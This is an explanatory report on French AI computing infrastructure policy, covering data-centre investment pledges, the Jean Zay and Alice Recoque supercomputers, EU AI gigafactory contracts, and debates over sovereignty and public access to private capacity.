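In a paper published on 10 February by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, Doan and colleagues argued that France needed more than twice as much. They wanted France to have AI computing capacity equal to 10% of America's, in line with the relative size of its economy, and calculated that this would be 5 to 6 GW by 2028.

The French and English versions of Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025) give different costs. The French version gives €250 to 300 billion for France and €600 to 850 billion for Europe. The English version gives €500 to 700 billion for Europe throughout, but its figure for France is €200 to 250 billion in the summary and €250 to 300 billion in the main text. At the paper's own price of €40 to 50 billion per gigawatt, the target of 5 to 6 GW would cost €200 to 300 billion, a range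 that covers all the figures for France. The €109 billion of pledges would then pay for between about a third and just over half of the target.

The result depends heavily on the chips. With H100s, which the paper prices at €15 to 23 billion per gigawatt installed, the same 5 to 6 GW would cost €75 to 138 billion. The pledges might have covered that, though the older chips would do less computing with the same electricity.

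The more basic disagreement is about what France needs. The paper's target is a share of a forecast in which American AI data centres grow from 3.3 GW in 2023 to 56 GW in 2028. Chappaz said the experts the government consulted had put French needs for the next few years at about the level of the pledges. That level was already more than a hundred times the power needed for the Commission on AI's 30,000 GPUs, so it is hard to call the government's ambition small unless France had to keep pace with the United States.

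### What had become of the pledges by late 2026

A more serious objection is that a pledge does not guarantee investment. The brochure's wording was often cautious: Digital Realty was "planning to potentially invest" its last €1 billion, and Apollo was "prepared to finance" energy projects. The agreement for Fluidstack's supercomputer was a memorandum of understanding with two ministers, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*. The 3 to 4 GW would also be more than ten times the 283 megawatts of data centres that the research firm DC Byte counted under construction in France in early 2025, as BeBeez reported.

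On 30 January 2026 the government brought the developers together at the finance ministry to show their progress. The list of suitable sites had grown from 35 to 63, and developers had secured 26 of them. Of the thirteen developers that had made announcements at the summit or at later investment events, more than 75%, or at least ten, had secured a site or were in the process of doing so. *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), a press release from the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, also says that developers were looking for 28.6 GW in total and that 5.8 GW had both a site and a commitment to connect it.

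This is real progress, because a site with a promised connection is the hardest thing to get. But the 5.8 GW includes projects that were not part of the €109 billion, and the release gives no figure for data centres in operation. The five fast-track sites in the release would each get more than 700 MW within three to four years, in 2029 or 2030. In February 2025 the government had hoped for 2028 or 2029.

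By June 2026, sixteen months after the summit, the Emirati campus had a site in Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. Its backers were the Emirati fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. An opponents' petition, GreenVoice's *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*, put its power at 1.4 GW, compared with the 1 GW announced at the summit. Planners were still holding meetings that month to explain the project to residents, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. The regional environmental authority had called the project's scale "extraordinary", which worried some residents.

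Brookfield also made its plans more definite at the Choose France summit on 1 June 2026, raising its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion and naming two sites in the north, one near Cambrai and one at Escaudain, which is one of the fast-track sites. MGX and Bpifrance said they would soon choose a second site, for about €7.5 billion. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* lists these announcements and a much larger one from a newcomer, SoftBank, which planned 5 GW in France, starting with €45 billion for 3.1 GW by 2031.

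*France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) reports new AI pledges of more than €110 billion and about 10 GW, including €75 billion from SoftBank. France had attracted about as much again in pledges before most of the first €109 billion could have turned into working data centres. Officials and investors were already warning that the grid and permits could cause delays.

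The queue of data-centre projects in France grew from 5 GW at the end of 2024 to 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026, according to Shift Project figures in Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). Some of these projects will never go ahead, but they can still hinder others. LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026) reports the Shift Project's warning that data centres are reserving power that factories need to stop burning fossil fuels.

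In November 2026, the state was still looking for more land and investors. La Lettre's *France's EDF plugs old power stations into data centre boom* (2026) reported that EDF was creating a unit to turn the sites of old fossil-fuel power stations into data centres. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reported that data centres again featured prominently at that month's investment event.

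## How public machines and private data centres fit together, and where they conflict

Jean Zay uses about 24 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average draw of 2.7 megawatts. The 30,000 H100s targeted by the Commission on AI would draw 21 megawatts, nearly eight times as much. The 1 gigawatt announced in 2025 for the Emirati campus is about 365 times Jean Zay's average draw.

These figures measure different things. Jean Zay's is a yearly average. The Commission's covers only the chips at full power, not the servers around them. The campus has not been built yet, and its figure is the most the whole site could draw, including cooling. If the campus averaged 60% of that maximum, it would still use about 220 times as much electricity as Jean Zay. Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. The target contained about 20 times as many H100s as Jean Zay has, but the ratio in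 megawatts is much smaller, partly because Jean Zay also powers older chips that do little of its computing.

These corrections are far too small to close the gap. Because the gap is so large, even a small part of a private campus could matter a great deal to public research. One per cent of a 1 GW site is 10 MW, more than three times what Jean Zay draws.

### Buying access instead of machines

In its November 2025 review, the Cour des comptes advised the state to secure access of this kind. Its budget figures help explain why. For the first phase of the national AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, the state planned to spend €1.53 billion and committed €1.27 billion. For the second phase, it announced €1.5 billion in 2021, then cut the budget to €1.06 billion. By 30 June 2025 it had committed €830 million of that and paid out €289 million, because most schemes started one to three years after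 the government announced them.

The first-phase figures are approximate because the administrations in charge had great difficulty reconstructing their accounts. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists €2.8 billion for the two phases. That is about the actual cost of the first phase plus the sum originally announced for the second, so it probably includes money that the state never budgeted.

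The court found that demand for computing was growing much faster than supply and that the state would no longer be able to finance most of the infrastructure. Until then, policy had mainly opened public machines to private users. The court argued that the state now had to define how researchers and companies could use privately owned machines that public money had partly financed. The state still pays for machines it fully controls where secrecy requires it. Asgard, a classified military supercomputer with no internet connection, cost €600 million and opened in September 2025.

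The court left the terms of these partnerships open. A contract would first have to set the price. Researchers use Jean Zay for free, so a public body would have to pay for their hours, and if it fixed the price for five years, it could end up paying too much as newer chips made computing cheaper. The contract would also have to specify how the operator supplies the reserved hours, because a laboratory training a large model needs hundreds of GPUs at once, often for weeks, and could do little with a million hours scattered over nights when demand is low. It would need rules on who waits when a paying customer wants the same chips. Somebody would also have to choose the projects, decide whether users must publish their results, and provide engineers to help them.

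The European Union has since drawn up a contract of roughly this kind for its gigafactories. EuroHPC, the European body that co-finances public supercomputers with member states, opened a call for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC and the participating states will buy computing time once the machines are running, rather than help pay for construction. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion article from a think tank, the EU's purchases are capped at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match them.

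France is in the smaller of the call's two lots, according to Agence Europe. Each project in that lot can receive up to €100 million from the EU in the first phase, for at least 25,000 of the most advanced AI processors. It can receive up to €400 million more in the second phase, when the total must reach 75,000 processors. If France matched the first €100 million, it and the EU could buy €200 million of computing time. At an assumed price of €4 per GPU hour, that is 50 million hours, nearly four times what Jean Zay's H100s can supply in a year. It is also less than a quarter of what 25,000 processors can supply in one year, and under 5% of what they can supply in five. At €2 per hour, the same money would buy twice the public share, so the price matters as much to researchers as the size of the grant.

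### Open research or paying customers

Jean Zay provides computing hours free of charge for open research, while private data centre operators sell their capacity. They prefer large customers with long contracts, because predictable income makes a data centre easier to finance. In Europe that customer is often Amazon, Microsoft or Google, as Open Future notes, citing the European Commission's impact assessment of its planned law on cloud and AI.

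The gigafactory call allows large foreign cloud companies to serve as "anchor customers" in the early years, and the services they run there may be exempt from the site's general sovereignty conditions. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, had objected in advance. It wrote that if such companies dominated the consortia or received the publicly funded capacity, Europe would be "reinforcing the very dependencies it set out to overcome" (European AI Forum, 2026).

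The practical case for admitting them is that European demand may not fill seven very large sites in 2028, and a half-empty data centre would lose money. Bidders that rely on a few large customers must also present a plan, with dates, for widening their customer base. But a cloud company with a long contract has little reason to leave when European start-ups need the space. The reserved public hours are the firmer protection because they do not depend on how the market develops.

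French deputies raised the same problem about a site already under development. DataOne, a data-centre company, bought two sites in Isère, near Grenoble and Lyon, and Core42, an Emirati company, is paying for the GPUs. The planned capacity is about 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 at many French data centres. At a hearing in April 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026), the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked who would use that capacity. She doubted that small French firms needed so much and suggested that the operators might have to open the site to American companies such as Amazon or OpenAI.

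Laurent Choukroun, who runs Oreus, the Marseille company that expects to operate the servers, agreed with her about small firms. He said Oreus would "clearly" not use 200 megawatts for its own purpose of bringing AI to French companies and public services. It would manage part of the capacity, and finding customers for the rest was more DataOne's job. A data centre in France can be useful to French companies even if most of its computing serves other customers.

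There is a milder conflict on the public machines, where companies and university laboratories compete for computing time. Between March and October 2025, according to GENCI's *Alice Recoque and AI Factory France* (2025), companies ran 81 of the 592 AI projects (14%) that obtained small, fast allocations on the national machines, and 28 of the 81 (35%) that obtained larger ones. The companies do open research in return, and many start-ups could not otherwise afford the computing time. But the machines are oversubscribed, so the hours companies use are not available to university laboratories. Affordable private capacity would ease the pressure by giving companies an alternative.

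### What counts as sovereign

The table applies the four senses of "sovereign" to Jean Zay, to the Isère sites and to Scaleway, the French cloud company owned by the Iliad group.

| Test | Jean Zay | DataOne, Isère | Scaleway |
|---|---|---|---|
| In France | Yes | Yes | Yes, at its French sites |
| Public owner | Yes | No: DataOne owns the buildings, Core42 the GPUs | No: French private owner |
| French law alone | Yes | Doubtful: the GPUs have an Emirati owner | Largely |
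| No foreign chips | No | No | No |

The three differ in who owns them and which laws apply to them, and this determines who can sell the capacity, redirect it or hand over the data on it. They don't differ in location or chips, and Scaleway buys GPUs from Nvidia just as GENCI does for Jean Zay.

DataOne uses American network equipment, and Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, asked whether the United States could obtain data through the supplier under Section 702 of its Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Charles-Antoine Beyney, DataOne's chief executive, said he did not know the legislation. He argued that DataOne was outside American law because it was a European company that supplied only electricity, cooling and physical security, and had no access to its customers' servers.

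Julien Lescoulié, the technical director of Oreus, said that during training the data sits on the machines beside the GPUs and does not travel over the network, so nobody can extract it that way. He accepted that inference uses an internet connection, so his argument applies better to a laboratory that trains a model on site than to a hospital or a bank that sends queries to one every day. Oreus expected to become the servers' exclusive operator, with staff on French contracts, but in April it had not yet completed the agreement with Core42.

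Choukroun pointed out that French law doesn't define sovereignty and said that a definition would be useful. Without one, Oreus has created its own score, similar to the nutrition labels on food. He described three criteria: where the equipment is, who controls the company and employs its staff, and who wrote the software. A site full of imported GPUs could score well on these criteria, which is defensible if the concern is access to data but not if the concern is a ban on chip exports.

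The campus at Fouju is harder to classify as public or private, because its Emirati, French and American backers include both public and private investors. Bpifrance's stake may give the state some influence, but a shareholder has no automatic right to computing time. Researchers would benefit more from a contract that reserved hours for them than from a minority share.

### Who pays, and who carries the risk

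CNRS pays about €3.4 million a year for Jean Zay's electricity, or about €142 per megawatt-hour. If the price rises, CNRS has to find more money or run the machine less. A private operator pays its own bill and can pass it on to customers, but it also gets public help through tax and network-charge reductions for large data centres. These could be worth up to €142 million a year to a 1 GW campus, more than three times the one-off amount France 2030 spent on enlarging Jean Zay.

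The comparison is a little unfair to the private route, because the state would collect none of the revenue it gives up through the reductions if the campus went to another country. EDF also gains a large customer for electricity that France now exports. But the reductions are still public support, and the state could reasonably ask for computing time in return.

The use of the grid and land raises a different problem, because it can burden people who never use the data centre. Other electricity customers pay for any grid reinforcement that the developer does not. A connection reserved for a data centre can delay a factory's connection, and the residents of Fouju live near the buildings. Jean Zay also places a burden on its area, but it is hundreds of times smaller and heats nearby homes.

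The gigafactory contract divides the financial risk more clearly. Private partners pay for the site in advance and bear the loss if it opens late or costs too much. The public buyers pay only for a working machine, but they must buy the agreed hours even if demand is weak or prices have fallen. In 2024 the Commission on AI proposed a similar guarantee of use with no stated limit, but the French government did not adopt it. The European version caps the public commitment, so the maximum cost is known.

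The EU has committed €1 billion to the gigafactories, and a further €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* (2026) describes the total of more than €30 billion as an investment target, with at least €20 billion to come from private sources. France planned to contribute €100 million, exactly enough to match the EU's maximum contribution to one project's first phase.

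### Attempts to join the two routes

AI Factory France is the broadest of the French efforts. GENCI leads it with about 20 partners, including CNRS, CEA, Inria, universities and the start-up campus Station F, where it officially opened on 7 November 2025 (SCAI, *AI Factory Press Release*, 2025). It has €30 million for three years. The partners offer researchers, companies and public services training, technical help and a single place to apply for time on the national machines. CNRS's computing centre has also added DALIA, a small system with newer Nvidia chips. The programme addresses the shortage of expert help that has held users back, but €10 million a year spread over so many services cannot buy much hardware.

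In June 2025, GENCI and CNRS announced a partnership with Scaleway to build what they called a public and private sovereign cloud for AI. A start-up uses machines provided by GENCI and CNRS while it does open research, then buys capacity from Scaleway once it serves paying customers. This should save the start-up from rebuilding its system for an unfamiliar cloud. GENCI's presentation mentions no hours on Scaleway's machines for public researchers, so the help seems to go only from the public machines to Scaleway's customers.

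The programme that AI Factory France and Nvidia launched in June 2026 follows a similar pattern. Start-ups in two Nvidia support schemes, Inception and Connect, can get access to national supercomputers, including Jean Zay, according to ServerNews' *Франция развивает ИИ-инфраструктуру в сотрудничестве с NVIDIA* (2026). The first participants included Pleias, which trains language models. The public side provides the computing time, and Nvidia its network. Start-ups get access faster, but they also learn to build on Nvidia's products at public expense, which benefits Nvidia. This fits awkwardly with a policy meant to reduce dependence, though Jean Zay's users already depend on Nvidia's chips.

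All three arrangements open public machines to companies or guide companies from public machines to private ones. The Cour des comptes thought this older policy insufficient. Only the gigafactories would give public users a contractual share of a privately run machine.

By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 proposals for AI gigafactory sites in 16 countries, according to its *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). The main French candidate is AION, a consortium of Ardian, Artefact, Bull, Capgemini, EDF, Iliad, Orange and Scaleway. It expects its data centre to cost €10 billion (Crellin and Marchandon, *French consortium to bid for EU's AI datacentre fund*, Reuters, 2026). EDF's announcement lists GENCI and Inria among a wider group of partners. Ardian would provide finance, EDF energy expertise, Bull the hardware and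 Scaleway the cloud platform. The data centre would serve public bodies and companies across the participating countries, especially start-ups and smaller firms.

Both phases of EU support, matched by France, would come to €1 billion, a tenth of AION's expected cost. The private partners would therefore have to find customers for most of the site. The state is also involved through two members of the consortium, EDF and Bull, which it has owned since March 2026. Because it would be buying hours from a consortium that includes its own companies, it would need to show that the price was fair.

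AION also faces competition from a proposed gigafactory in the Czech Republic. Boero (2026), in *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA*, reported in October that Bull had signed an agreement with the Czech operator ČRA to support the project. The two projects would be in the same lot, which has room for four winners from five countries. Bull, which is owned by the French state, is thus helping a rival of the French bid, although it could sell machines to either.

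A second consortium with French plans, ÆTHER, was in advanced talks in July about two campuses near Strasbourg, according to ServerNews' *Консорциум ÆTHER готов взяться за реиндустриализацию и ИИ-возрождение Европы* (2026). ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026) reports that the consortium proposes to use processors from the French company SiPearl and the Dutch company Axelera. This would go further towards sovereignty in chips than any other French project. But SiPearl designs general-purpose processors and Axelera's chips are mainly for inference, so training large models would probably still require American GPUs. The call allows hardware from Europe or "likeminded countries", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

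Bidding for the AI gigafactories closed on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists early 2027 as the selection date, with sites expected to begin operating within 18 months. If France wins a gigafactory and the builders keep to that timetable, the site should open by the second half of 2028.

### What Alice Recoque changes

The Alice Recoque supercomputer will add public capacity sooner. GENCI puts its full cost at €554 million over five years. EuroHPC pays half, and the other half comes from French funders, including the research ministry, France 2030 and two research institutes, with contributions from the Netherlands and Greece. GENCI was still looking for industrial partners in October 2025. The CEA will host the machine at its computing centre south of Paris.

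Bull is building it under a €365 million contract, according to *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l’IA de demain* (Leroy, 2026). Most of the remaining €189 million presumably covers electricity and other running costs. The design announced in November 2025 uses about 12 megawatts of power. Its processors and GPUs come from the American company AMD, so it will reduce France's reliance on Nvidia but not on the United States.

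The Cour des comptes expected construction of Alice Recoque to finish by the end of 2026. In July, EuroHPC counted it among its deployed supercomputers, but in mid-November Leroy described it as a future machine and reported that Bull needed to produce 94 racks for it. It therefore looks very unlikely to enter regular service before 2027.

Alice Recoque would have the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, about 17 times as many as Jean Zay and more than four-fifths of the Commission on AI's target for the private sector in 2026. The Cour des comptes expects French public capacity to grow sixfold, to 1.2 exaflop/s. French AI researchers will get much less than the machine's full capacity. EuroHPC normally distributes time in proportion to its funding, so about half the hours should go to users chosen at European level. The machine will also run simulations for climate science, medical research and nuclear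 deterrence.

The new machine would use 12 megawatts, about 1% of the power planned for the Emirati campus. Even so, a French laboratory could use it to run far larger experiments than Jean Zay allows, without first finding a commercial sponsor. It is not designed for the everyday inference that companies and public services need, and will not provide it.
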